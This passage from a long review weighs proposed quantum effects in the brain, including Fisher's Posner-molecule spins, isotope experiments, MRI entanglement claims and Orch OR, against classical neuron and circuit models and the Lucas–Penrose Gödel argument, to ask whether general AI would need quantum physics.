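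Player and Hore assumed a rigid, symmetrical cluster. In *The Biological Qubit*, Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022) simulated 102 possible shapes of the cluster and recalculated the coupling strengths for each. In 95% of them, the pair lost its entanglement in under a second. In the longest-lived case, entanglement disappeared and then briefly returned at 119 seconds.

They add that a Posner molecule would need about 14 hours to drift one centimetre, the length they assume for an axon. By the same formula, it would drift about 45 micrometres in one second, far enough to reach neighbouring synapses. A lifetime of one second would therefore rule out entanglement carried by drifting molecules between distant parts of the brain, but not every version of the idea.

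Singlets lasted much longer in a smaller cluster, the calcium phosphate dimer Ca₆(PO₄)₄, which has four phosphorus nuclei instead of six. A pair of dimers kept its singlet for hundreds of seconds whatever their shape. Each coupling between nuclei adds frequencies to the motion of the spins, and the singlet fades as the oscillations drift out of phase. Agarwal and colleagues count about two million frequencies for a pair of asymmetric Posner molecules and 7,380 for a pair of asymmetric dimers. But nobody appears to have observed the dimer in an experiment, and Fisher derived his binding rule for the Posner molecule.

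| Estimate | Lifetime | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, free phosphate | about 1 second | Attached hydrogen nucleus |
| Fisher, Posner molecule | 1 day, later 21 days | Hydrogen nuclei in water |
| Player and Hore, Posner molecule | at most 37 minutes | Phosphorus nuclei in the same cluster |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Posner molecule | under 1 second in 95% of shapes | Spreading among the six nuclei |
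| Agarwal and colleagues, dimer | 100 to 1,000 seconds | The same, with four nuclei |

Even the shortest of these coherence times is far longer than a spike, so decoherence does not rule out Fisher's proposal the way it rules out a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. The proposal's other steps are more doubtful.

### The other steps of the proposal

The binding rule depends on the Posner molecule looking the same after a third of a turn. Earlier simulations by Agarwal's group found that the cluster shifts among shapes that mostly lack this symmetry. Without it, the σ values are undefined and the rule linking spin to calcium no longer applies. Player and Hore think that magnetic interactions in the cluster would break the rule even if the symmetry held.

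The enzyme step is also in doubt. Gassab and colleagues cite work from 2022 that combined experiments on pyrophosphate with realistic simulations and suggested that splitting it is an inefficient way to create and keep entanglement. Agarwal and colleagues note that singlets in common phosphorus compounds last from under half a second to a few tens of seconds in the laboratory, and probably for less time in living tissue. It is still unknown whether pyrophosphatase prefers singlets.

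Some experimental support comes from *The Quantum Brain*, a doctoral thesis by Straub that Fisher co-supervised. Straub reports that Posner molecules are stable in simulated body fluid. Phosphate solutions also gave unexpected magnetic resonance signals, which Straub attributes to previously unseen clumps of phosphate. Straub concludes that the results verify key predictions of the theory, namely that the clusters exist and that lithium isotopes affect calcium phosphate differently. The experiments did not detect entanglement.

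Fisher proposed a test for entanglement in which the enzyme produces phosphates in a solution containing calcium. Researchers would divide the solution between two containers, make the clusters melt and watch for flashes from a dye that glows when it meets calcium. If flashes in the two containers coincided, Fisher would take this as a sign of entanglement. Coincidences alone would not be enough, because pairs of spins that left the enzyme pointing in definite, opposite directions would be correlated without being entangled. Gassab and colleagues therefore ask for correlations that no classical mixture of such pairs could produce, as well as direct detection of the clusters in tissue and measurements of how long their spin states last there. In their 2026 review, they class the proposal as speculative.

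### What entangled phosphates could compute

In 1998 Bruce Kane proposed a quantum computer made of phosphorus nuclei embedded in silicon. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) compares it with Fisher's model of the brain. Both store information in phosphorus nuclei surrounded by atoms that have no spin. Kane's machine also has electrodes above each nucleus and between neighbours. With these and radio pulses, an operator can turn a chosen spin, link it to the next one and read the answer. Fisher's neurons have only the enzyme, which always makes the same kind of pair, and the binding reaction, which happens when two clusters collide.

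*Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out how well phosphorus spins could store, send and process information if Fisher were right, but it sometimes assumes complete control over the atoms and molecules to make the problem tractable. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that Fisher's mechanism might alter reaction rates in an otherwise classical brain but would hardly amount to quantum computing. A network of many entangled clusters could in principle be hard for an ordinary computer to simulate, but nobody has proposed a task that such a network would perform for the brain, or an algorithm for performing it.

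### The magnetic sense of birds

There is a stronger case that quantum physics can affect animals through electron spins. A radical pair is two molecules, each with an unpaired electron, whose joint spin state can change the outcome of a chemical reaction. Such pairs may explain how migrating birds sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The leading candidate for the sensor is cryptochrome, a light-sensitive protein.

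Light moves an electron from one molecule to another and leaves two unpaired electrons, typically in the singlet state. Magnetic nuclei near each electron make the two spins turn at different rates, so the pair alternates between singlet and triplet states. The Earth's magnetic field alters this alternation by an amount that depends on the field's angle to the protein. Singlet and triplet pairs form different chemical products, so the quantities of these products vary with the field's direction.

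An electron's magnetic moment is about 1,600 times that of a phosphorus nucleus, and the Earth's field turns a free electron spin about 1.4 million times a second. A radical pair therefore has to last about a microsecond for the field to affect it, and Adams and Petruccione cite lifetimes in that range.

The energy involved is tiny, nearly five million times smaller than the thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. The field can still affect the reaction because light supplies the energy, so the field does not have to push the reaction over a barrier. It only changes which state the spins are in when the products form.

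Gassab and colleagues base the case for the radical-pair mechanism on models with realistic chemistry, simulations, and laboratory experiments on similar radical pairs. These lines of evidence agree, but no single experiment settles the question. They consider the mechanism viable and physically serious but less well established than cases such as tunnelling in enzymes. Some animals may instead sense the magnetic field with crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral. Replacing atoms in cryptochrome with other isotopes would be a useful test, because simulations predict that swapping hydrogen for deuterium, carbon-12 for carbon-13 or nitrogen-14 for nitrogen-15 would alter its sensitivity.

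If the mechanism is confirmed, birds will have a sensor that depends on quantum spin but does not compute. Each radical pair evolves independently, without a sequence of controlled operations, and the bird uses the average over many pairs. According to Adams and Petruccione, the chemistry doesn't even require the electrons to be entangled, only that singlets and triplets react differently. The spin states' microsecond lifetime is enough for a compass because the reaction products last longer, but a quantum state that took part in neural signalling would need to last for milliseconds. Ordinary computers routinely simulate small radical pairs, and a machine that needs a compass can use a cheap electronic magnetometer.

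### Lithium, xenon and the effect of changing an isotope

Theories based on spin make a prediction that other theories of the brain do not. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, Fisher's proposal implies that isotopes with different nuclear spins should produce detectable differences in physiology or behaviour. Isotopes of the same element have the same electrons and therefore almost the same chemistry. But they differ in mass as well as spin, so an experiment that compares two isotopes changes both.

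Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is the main test case. Two lithium ions might replace the central calcium in a Posner molecule, and their spins would then disturb the phosphorus. Fisher pointed to a 1986 experiment in which rats received either lithium-6 or lithium-7 over a long period. Mothers on lithium-6 were unusually alert and those on lithium-7 unusually sluggish, and the isotopes also changed how they cared for their young. An article on the experiment from the KITP, a theoretical physics institute in Santa Barbara, emphasizes that the two isotopes had opposite effects.

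*Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence since and cites four papers that report isotope-dependent behaviour in rats. In the most clinically relevant, researchers made rats hyperactive with ketamine, a common model of mania, and fed them lithium in palatable food. Blood levels of the two isotopes were similar, but only lithium-6 counteracted the hyperactivity. Lithium-6 is also somewhat more toxic to mice, and the dose that kills half of them is 13.2 milliequivalents per kilogram, compared with 15.9 for lithium-7.

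Mass could explain some of this. Lithium-7 is 17% heavier than lithium-6, a large difference for isotopes. The KITP article points out that a lithium ion in water has a tight shell of four water molecules and a second of about twelve. With both shells, the hydrated ions differ in mass by only about 0.3%, so one is unlikely to move through water much faster than the other. But an ion has to shed water to pass through a narrow channel or settle inside a cluster, and then the full difference returns. Delacour and colleagues also list an older finding that rat cortex accumulates about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. If that is right, rats with equal lithium levels in the blood could have had unequal doses in the brain, which could explain the difference in behaviour without spin.

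In *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* (2023), Deline, Straub and colleagues, including Fisher, looked for a mechanism. Mitochondria absorb calcium and store it as calcium phosphate, and in neurons this affects the release of neurotransmitters. The researchers added calcium to isolated mouse mitochondria every ten minutes for 100 minutes and measured how much they absorbed. Lithium raised the calcium capacity of brain mitochondria and lowered that of liver mitochondria, and lithium-7 had the larger effect in both. The researchers also mixed calcium and phosphate in lithium solutions and found, using light scattering, that the isotopes led to different particle sizes.

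The particle experiment used lithium at 125 millimoles per litre, more than a hundred times the level doctors aim for in patients. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, since lithium-7 had the stronger effect in mitochondria and lithium-6 in the ketamine experiment. On the other hand, the researchers found that mitochondria, nerve endings and whole cells took up the two isotopes equally, which counts against an explanation based on transport and conflicts with the older result from the cortex. Other groups have found no isotope difference in lithium's two classic enzyme targets, in a sodium channel or in the mitochondrial pump that exchanges lithium for calcium.

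Delacour and colleagues consider mass and spin both possible explanations and call the physical reason speculative. Even if spin is responsible, it might act classically, for instance by changing how quickly particles grow, without any entanglement between neurons. They also say that nobody has yet tested in living neurons whether the mitochondrial difference alters signalling. Fisher wrote in 2015 that reproducing the experiment on rat mothers would be "paramount". Delacour and colleagues say that whether isotope effects matter is still "to be determined".

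Xenon, an anaesthetic gas that is almost chemically inert, gives a cleaner comparison. In 2018 Li and colleagues compared four of its isotopes in mice and reported that the two with a nuclear spin, xenon-129 and xenon-131, were less potent than the two without, xenon-132 and xenon-134. Mass is an unlikely explanation, since xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%. Wiest and Puniani say the finding would be baffling if anaesthetics acted only by ordinary chemical binding, and they count it in favour of a quantum theory of consciousness.

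The finding also fits a smaller conclusion. A xenon nucleus with a spin could influence a nearby unpaired electron, which might slightly change a reaction involving radical pairs, as in the bird's compass. That would be a quantum effect on how the drug works at the level of molecules, and it would leave open whether the neurons that the drug silences compute classically. The experiment would be stronger evidence if another laboratory repeated it.

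Gassab and colleagues report a related result from 2026, in which magnetic isotopes changed how fast tubulin assembled into microtubules in a test tube. The result is consistent with a radical-pair mechanism, but they say it needs independent replication and does not show a quantum function in living cells.

### A heartbeat signal in brain scans

In 2022, Kerskens and Pérez published the claim that comes closest to direct evidence of entanglement in a living human brain. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet to align a small majority of the spins of hydrogen nuclei in the body's water, tips them with radio pulses, and records the signal they give off. Kerskens and Pérez argued that these spins could serve as probes, because if some unknown process in the brain can entangle them with one another, that process cannot be classical.

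They used an unusual pulse sequence that suppresses the ordinary signal and keeps one called zero-quantum coherence, which depends jointly on the spins of pairs of nuclei. In conscious volunteers they found a signal that followed the heartbeat and looked like the heartbeat-evoked potential, the brain's small electrical response to each beat. They took this to mean that the brain contains an entangled state that can couple to the spins in water. According to Wiest and Puniani, the quality of the signal correlated with how well people did on a short-term memory test, and its presence depended on whether people were awake or asleep.

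The signal does not by itself establish entanglement, because a signal can depend on two spins together without those spins being entangled. At body temperature in a typical 3-tesla scanner, the spins that point with the field outnumber those that point against it by only about ten in every million, so a pair of spins is almost completely random. Its probability of being in the singlet state is very close to 1/4, well below the 1/2 that marked entanglement in the Posner simulations. Kerskens and Pérez did not measure entanglement directly, so their conclusion rests on the argument that no classical process could have produced the signal.

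That argument is hard to defend for a signal tied to the heartbeat. Each beat sends a pulse of blood into the head and slightly moves the brain, and MRI is sensitive to both flow and motion. Sleep changes heart rate, breathing and blood flow, so a classical signal could also differ between sleep and waking. The correlation with memory shows at most that the signal is related to some feature of the brain or circulation that varies between people. Wiest and Puniani mention a published challenge to the entanglement interpretation and object that its author offered no classical account of the signal. The lack of such an account is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish entanglement. Wiest and Puniani also propose microtubules as the source, although the scans provide no evidence for this.

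A convincing test would measure an entanglement witness, a quantity that no unentangled state could produce. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026), a review that covers these scans, reports that researchers have not yet established such a witness for biological tissue, that replication is limited, and that classical dynamics can reproduce many supposed quantum signatures. It concludes that no study has yet demonstrated entanglement in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems.

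## How far classical neuroscience explains neurons and circuits

Direct searches have not yet found a quantum state that changes what neurons signal. Errors in the predictions of classical models, which omit such a state, would be indirect evidence for one. Neuroscientists have tested these models since the 1950s, so there is plenty of data to check for such errors.

### The equations of a spike

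Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard model of the spike in 1952, after measuring the currents that cross the membrane of a squid's giant axon. They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is its capacity to store charge and I is the current that arrives from elsewhere. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a small constant leak. In each one, g is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for those ions and E is the voltage at which their net flow stops. The quantities m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe gates in the channels, which open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. For the potassium gates,

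dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

A potassium channel conducts only when all four of its gates are open, which is why n, the probability that a gate is open, appears to the fourth power. If each gate is open half the time, 6% of the channels conduct, compared with 66% if each is open 90% of the time. The potassium current therefore starts late and then rises steeply, after the sodium has flowed in.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the rates to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed, then calculated what the membrane would do when the voltage was free to change. The equations produced a spike with a threshold, a realistic shape and a speed of 18.8 metres per second along the axon. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. Decades later, structural biologists found that potassium channels do consist of four subunits.

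The equations describe averages over many channels. A single channel opens and closes at random because of thermal motion. If N channels are each open with probability p, the open fraction fluctuates by about √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is one half, that is 0.5% of the channels if there are 10,000 and 5% if there are 100. This noise hardly matters in a squid's giant axon, but in the thinnest axons a few chance openings can set off a spike. Modellers simulate the noise by treating the rates in the equations as probabilities and drawing random numbers.

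### What dendrites add

A cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses, most of them on its dendrites. The voltage change from each one shrinks as it spreads towards the cell body and fades within tens of milliseconds. In the simplest models, the neuron just adds up these changes.

Dendrites do more than add up their inputs. One type of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, passes current only if glutamate has arrived and the voltage nearby has already risen. Neighbouring synapses that fire together can therefore produce a much larger response than the same synapses would if scattered, so each branch acts somewhat like a small neuron with its own threshold. In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported that some dendrites in human cortex respond most strongly to an input just above threshold and more weakly to a larger one. Such a branch could respond to either of two inputs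 but not to both together, which a unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do.

A single neuron is more capable than a unit in most artificial networks because of its voltage and ion channels. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the difference by training artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one large neuron from rat cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation.

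This result doesn't show whether real neurons are classical, because the target was itself a classical simulation. Recordings from living cells are better evidence. In 2006 Renaud Jolivet, Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues injected fluctuating currents into 24 neurons from rat cortex and tried to predict the spikes. Their model, far simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's, filtered the current and compared the result with a moving threshold. For strongly fluctuating currents it predicted up to 75% of the spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a neuron does not respond identically when it receives the same current twice. Current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where Hameroff and Penrose place the quantum process, so the result constrains their theory less than it may seem to.

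### Models built from wiring diagrams

Models of whole circuits test whether signals between neurons are enough to explain what the circuits do. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model based on the wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding inputs and spiking. The only other information was which chemical messenger each neuron probably releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They checked further predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies.

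In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the wiring diagram, then trained the network to detect motion, which set the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses. The model's neurons behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings of neural activity.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model of the whole fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. The model's wiring diagram lacks the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs, so separately built controllers turned the brain's output into movement. A diagram covering both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,000 neurons, came out in October 2025. The largest detailed simulation so far is of a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10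 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer in November 2025. The run showed that such a simulation is possible, but not that it behaves like a mouse's cortex, because nobody has measured most of the properties it needs.

All these models leave a lot out. The fly model has no spontaneous activity, no gap junctions, no learning, and none of the slower chemical signals that change a circuit's state when an animal is hungry or alert. A wiring diagram does not show how strong most synapses are or which channels each neuron has. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nematode worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded the rest in 2023, the signals differed from what the diagram predicted. This was partly because neurons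 also release small proteins that reach cells with which they have no synapse. That process is classical, and adding classical processes of this kind has so far improved the models.

### Timing, error correction and evidence from psychology

Litt and colleagues argue that quantum computation would add nothing to this kind of explanation. They compare the millisecond precision of spikes with the coherence times Tegmark calculated, and conclude that quantum events average out as noise. They allow that very short events might somehow restructure a neuron and so have a longer-lasting effect, but consider this biologically implausible. Their timing argument counts against short-lived states but not against Fisher's nuclear spins, which stay coherent for longer than a spike lasts in nearly every estimate.

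Litt and colleagues also doubt that evolution would arrive at the kind of error correction quantum computers use. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't do this, because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state and because measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. Engineers instead spread the information over several entangled qubits and measure only joint properties, which reveal an error without revealing the data. Litt and colleagues quote Subhash Kak, who favours the idea of a quantum brain, as conceding that the known techniques rest on "very artificial and unrealistic assumptions". This is a serious difficulty for any long quantum calculation in the brain, though a process of only a few steps could perhaps do without correction.

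Some of Litt and colleagues' other biological points are weaker. They say that even moderate blows to the head would end any quantum coherence, but a blow would barely disturb a spin inside a molecule. They also ask why microtubules should compute in neurons when carrots and rutabagas have them too. Their presence in plants doesn't rule this out, since plant cells also have ion channels, which neurons use to signal. Proponents do still need to explain how microtubules in brains differ from those elsewhere, and how that difference accounts for the different abilities of different species. Litt and colleagues contrast microtubules with spindle neurons, large cells that they link to self-control and believed only humans and great apes had. Biologists have since found such cells in whales, elephants and macaques, which weakens the example.

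The psychological argument is that no known mental ability requires a quantum explanation. Hameroff had proposed that anaesthesia does, but by 2006 pharmacologists could explain much of it through ion channels that respond to chemical messengers, and every general anaesthetic in use acted on at least one of these channels. Penrose proposed mathematical insight, but the dispute over that is about a theorem of logic, not neural data. Litt and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who invoke quantum physics, which is reasonable given the record of classical models.

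Koch and Hepp reach a similar view. They argue that receptors and ion channels are large enough to treat as classical objects, and that signalling itself destroys any coherent state. They infer that spikes can carry only classical information between neurons. A quantum process could still run inside one cell, but ordinary signalling could not entangle cells with each other. A theory that relies on a quantum state spanning many neurons therefore needs another channel, such as gap junctions or drifting molecules.

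### Small fluctuations in a chaotic brain

Jedlicka (2017), in *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, doubts that quantum events average out, because the brain has many feedback loops and small disturbances grow in chaotic systems. A disturbance that doubled every 10 milliseconds would be about a thousand times larger after a tenth of a second. Jedlicka also cites evidence that neural networks operate near a critical point between order and disorder, where a small input to one neuron occasionally sets off an avalanche of activity. If the random opening of an ion channel is partly a quantum event, it could cause a spike that would not otherwise have happened, and perhaps a different decision. Koch has conceded elsewhere that this cannot be ruled out.

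Michael London and colleagues estimated from experiments in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of rat cortex causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the cortex must be very noisy and probably relies on average firing rates, because a code that depended on the exact time of every spike would not work with so much noise.

Amplified quantum noise is not quantum computation. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Satinover, whom Jedlicka quotes in support, says that quantum effects influence which of many possible solutions the brain selects but do not produce "classically impossible solutions". A classical program that draws random numbers with the same statistics would select each solution as often as the brain does. It would not reproduce the exact choices a particular person made, but general AI doesn't require that. Jedlicka acknowledges that direct evidence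 of non-trivial quantum effects in neurons is still missing.

### Variable spikes and moments of perception

Proponents of Orch OR cite neural variability among the things that classical models have not explained. A neuron in the cortex of an awake animal responds differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and Hameroff and Penrose suggest that collapses in microtubules account for some of the variation.

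Most of the apparent noise in neurons' firing seems to come from their input. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected currents into neurons in slices of rat cortex. A constant current produced spikes whose timing drifted from trial to trial, but a fluctuating current like the one a neuron receives in the brain produced spikes that repeated to within a millisecond. The machinery that generates spikes is therefore fairly reliable. In a living animal the input changes constantly, because the animal moves and its alertness varies. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice and found that much of the supposed noise varied with the movements of the animal's face.

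The varying spike threshold that Hameroff and Penrose cite also has two proposed classical explanations. In 2006 Björn Naundorf and colleagues reported that spikes in cortical neurons start more abruptly, and from more variable voltages, than Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predict. They suggested that sodium channels help one another open. David McCormick and colleagues replied that the spike begins in the axon and travels back to the cell body, where the electrode was, and that the standard equations reproduce the observations when a model includes this.

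The other gap concerns perception. Some experiments suggest that the brain perceives the world in separate cycles, so two flashes within one cycle can look like one. Wiest and Puniani consider such cycles established, and argue that classical models have neither explained why they occur nor described them with realistic neural mechanisms. The cycles follow naturally from Orch OR, because each collapse is a separate event. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, adds that a quantum state could explain how separate features combine into one experience, and how experience can have effects.

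Classical circuits produce cycles easily. When excitatory neurons fire, they activate inhibitory neurons, which silence them for some milliseconds until the inhibition wears off and they fire again. Simulations of this loop with ordinary synapses produce rhythms of 30 to 80 cycles per second. Psychologists still dispute whether perception runs in cycles and, if so, which rhythm sets their length. Orch OR does not settle the length either, since Hameroff and Penrose first chose the collapse time to match a rhythm of 40 cycles per second and later shortened it to less than a millionth of a second.

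The unity of experience is harder to explain, for classical and quantum accounts alike. If classical models do fail there, they fail to explain why a process feels like something. Evidence for quantum computation would instead have to be an error in predicted spikes or behaviour. The error would have to persist when modellers add the missing channels, chemical signals and inputs, and change when an experimenter disturbs only the proposed quantum state. The isotope experiments come closest to that design, but so far they lack recordings that trace an effect from a spin to a spike.

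### Quantum mathematics without quantum physics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* separates theories that place quantum processes in the brain from theories that use quantum concepts without referring to brain activity. Psychologists' "quantum cognition" is the second kind. *Quantum and quantum-like effects across neuroscience* (Wiest and Gupta, 2026) reports that researchers have used quantum probability for about 30 years to describe answers that look irrational by classical standards.

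The standard example is the effect of question order. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. In a quantum model, an arrow represents a person's opinion, and each question has a "yes" direction. The chance of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, and answering turns the arrow to the direction of the answer.

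Suppose that yes to question A lies 30 degrees from the arrow and yes to question B lies 60 degrees from it on the same side. The chance of answering yes to A and then yes to B is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. In the reverse order it is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. The model also predicts that the chance of giving two different answers is the same in either order, 25% in this example. In 2014 Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues found that this prediction held closely in 70 national surveys.

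That is an impressive success for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but it is a success in psychology. The calculation above can be done on a pocket calculator, and a person's first answer can change what comes to mind for the second without any quantum physics. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the quantum state with ordinary probabilities, then approximates the resulting model with a neural network, noting similarities to the networks behind large language models. Jedlicka suggested that if the brain uses quantum physics, detailed classical models will fail to reproduce quantum-like decisions. The work of Tresp and colleagues makes that test doubtful, because a classical network can imitate much of the mathematics.

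Physics World's *Quantum behaviour in brain neurons looks theoretically possible* describes a model proposed by the physicist Partha Ghose and the neuroscientist Dimitris Pinotsis, which starts from the random fluctuations of a neuron's voltage below the threshold for a spike. In 1966 the mathematician Edward Nelson had derived the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum physics, from a kind of classical random motion, and Ghose and Pinotsis applied the same idea to the voltage. They also rewrote the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified version of Hodgkin and Huxley's, in Schrödinger form. Their equation has a "neuronal constant" in place of Planck's constant and predicts that neurons have distinct energy levels.

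The derivation alone does not support Pinotsis's suggestion that entanglement might survive at large scales. It starts from classical equations, so if the two descriptions are equivalent, the classical one already describes everything the neuron does. The new equation gives the probability of each voltage, and a neuron whose voltage is merely uncertain is not in a superposition of voltages. Nelson's random motion is also frictionless, while a neuron's membrane constantly leaks charge, so neuronal noise may not have the required form. Nobody has yet observed the energy levels or the constant, and Ghose hopes that neuroscientists will help design experiments to measure them.

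Pusuluk (2026), in *The physical basis of information flow in neural matter*, also offers a framework that goes beyond the current data. Parts of a system can be related in ways that do not show when each part is examined alone. For example, two sites in an ion channel might each hold an ion half the time whether they fill independently or always together. Pusuluk proposes that such hidden relations influence how heat, charge and signals move through neural tissue, but does not claim large-scale quantum cognition. Because the relations could be quantum or classical, finding such an influence would not show that it was quantum.

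### The reviews of 2026

Several 2026 reviews assess the whole field. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds much stronger support for quantum models of behaviour than for quantum states in the brain, and warns that features such as context dependence may arise from large classical networks. It also revives an argument by Bernard Baars and David Edelman that large-scale activity in the cortex and thalamus differs reliably between conscious and unconscious states, whereas microtubules are present in both. Ikrar, Muchsin and Sophian's *Quantum Approaches to Brain and Mind* is more favourable, finding "tentative support" for quantum processes in neural tissue, based on quantum biology and brain imaging. But the firmest results in quantum biology come from enzymes, and the imaging results still have plausible classical explanations.

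*Quantum theories of consciousness*, by the philosophers Xun Ma and Aoping Wang, is the most systematic assessment of these theories. They require a theory to be physically feasible in warm, wet tissue, to include a bridge principle (a rule that connects its quantum process to what an experience is like), and to make predictions that distinguish it from classical alternatives.

| Proposal | Feasible in tissue | Bridge to experience | Testable |
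|---|---|---|---|
| Orch OR | Some support, unproven in living brains | Most developed, incomplete | Yes, with anaesthetics and light |
| Fisher's nuclear spins | Uncertain | Missing | Yes, with isotopes, but few tests so far |
| Entanglement in brain scans | Most disputed | Missing | Yes, but not yet replicated |

Ma and Wang conclude that no proposal passes all three. They also describe an experiment that provided evidence against the nuclear-spin idea. In 2020 Chen and colleagues deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in the fluid around the brain, then reversed the effect with either calcium-40, whose nucleus has no spin, or calcium-43, whose nucleus does. The two isotopes reversed it equally well.

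Ma and Wang's review is, if anything, generous to Orch OR. It says that the study of microtubule drugs in mice broadly replicated the one in rats, although the closest relative of the rat drug made mice more sensitive to the anaesthetic rather than less. It also says that Tegmark assumed a separation of 10⁻¹⁸ metres for superpositions in microtubules, but he assumed 24 nanometres.

Their tests concern consciousness, but general AI depends on what a system can do, so the bridge to experience matters less here than the other two. A theory without that bridge could still matter for AI if it correctly predicted something about thinking or behaviour that classical models got wrong. Ma and Wang ask researchers to preregister such tests, run them in several laboratories, publish null results, and drop any proposal that keeps failing.

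## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's case for quantum physics in the brain began with Gödel's theorem rather than with the study of neurons. He thinks the theorem shows that mathematicians can do something no computer can, and he looked for a physical process that would make this possible. He told Times Higher Education that he first came across the theorem as a postgraduate at Cambridge in the late 1950s, and that it suggested to him that "our picture of physics needs to be extended". If his argument works, it gives us a reason to expect an uncomputable process in the brain, even though no experiment has found one.

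### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a computer can check any proposed proof. A computer can also list the system's theorems, the statements it proves, by going through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and printing the conclusion of each valid proof. A formal system is therefore equivalent to a machine that prints theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

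In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system F that can do basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers. He first gave every formula and every proof a code number. "This number encodes a proof of that formula" then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can check much as it checks a multiplication. With this device he built a sentence, G(F), for which F proves:

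G(F) is true if and only if F has no proof of G(F).

Suppose F had a proof of G(F). F could check the proof's code number, so it would also prove that G(F) has a proof, which is the negation of G(F). F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and so G(F) is true.

This reasoning is elementary enough to be formalized in F, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". Since a consistent F cannot prove G(F), it cannot prove its own consistency either. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most replies to Penrose depend on it.

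In *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997), Penrose illustrates the first theorem with a puzzle about numbers. The puzzle starts with 4, written as 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next step writes 26 in base 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and the base goes up by one at each later step. The sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an immense time, but it eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has about 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, whatever number it starts from. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Goodstein's result cannot be derived from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

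People can therefore see truths that cannot be proved from those axioms. But Goodstein's proof uses infinite numbers from set theory, and a machine that works from the axioms of set theory can produce the same proof. The example shows that people are not limited to one particular F, but Penrose needs to show this for every F.

### The argument in steps

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that the theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", mechanism being the view that minds work as machines do. He later explained, in Lucas (2003), *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, why he had not used Alan Turing's theorem about programs that never stop, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. Gödel's theorem gave him something more, because it raises the question of truth: the sentence that the machine cannot prove is one we can recognise as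 true. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Its simplest form is this:

1. Suppose that a machine F captures all our mathematical reasoning.
2. We know that F is consistent. (**This is the disputed premise.**)
3. We know, from Gödel's theorem, that if F is consistent then G(F) is true.
4. So we know that G(F) is true.
5. But a consistent F cannot prove G(F).
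6. So F does not capture all our reasoning, contrary to the assumption. F could have been any machine, so we are not machines.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that a machine could in principle have all human cognitive abilities. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* reports that most scholars reject the argument.

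### Knowing that the machine is consistent

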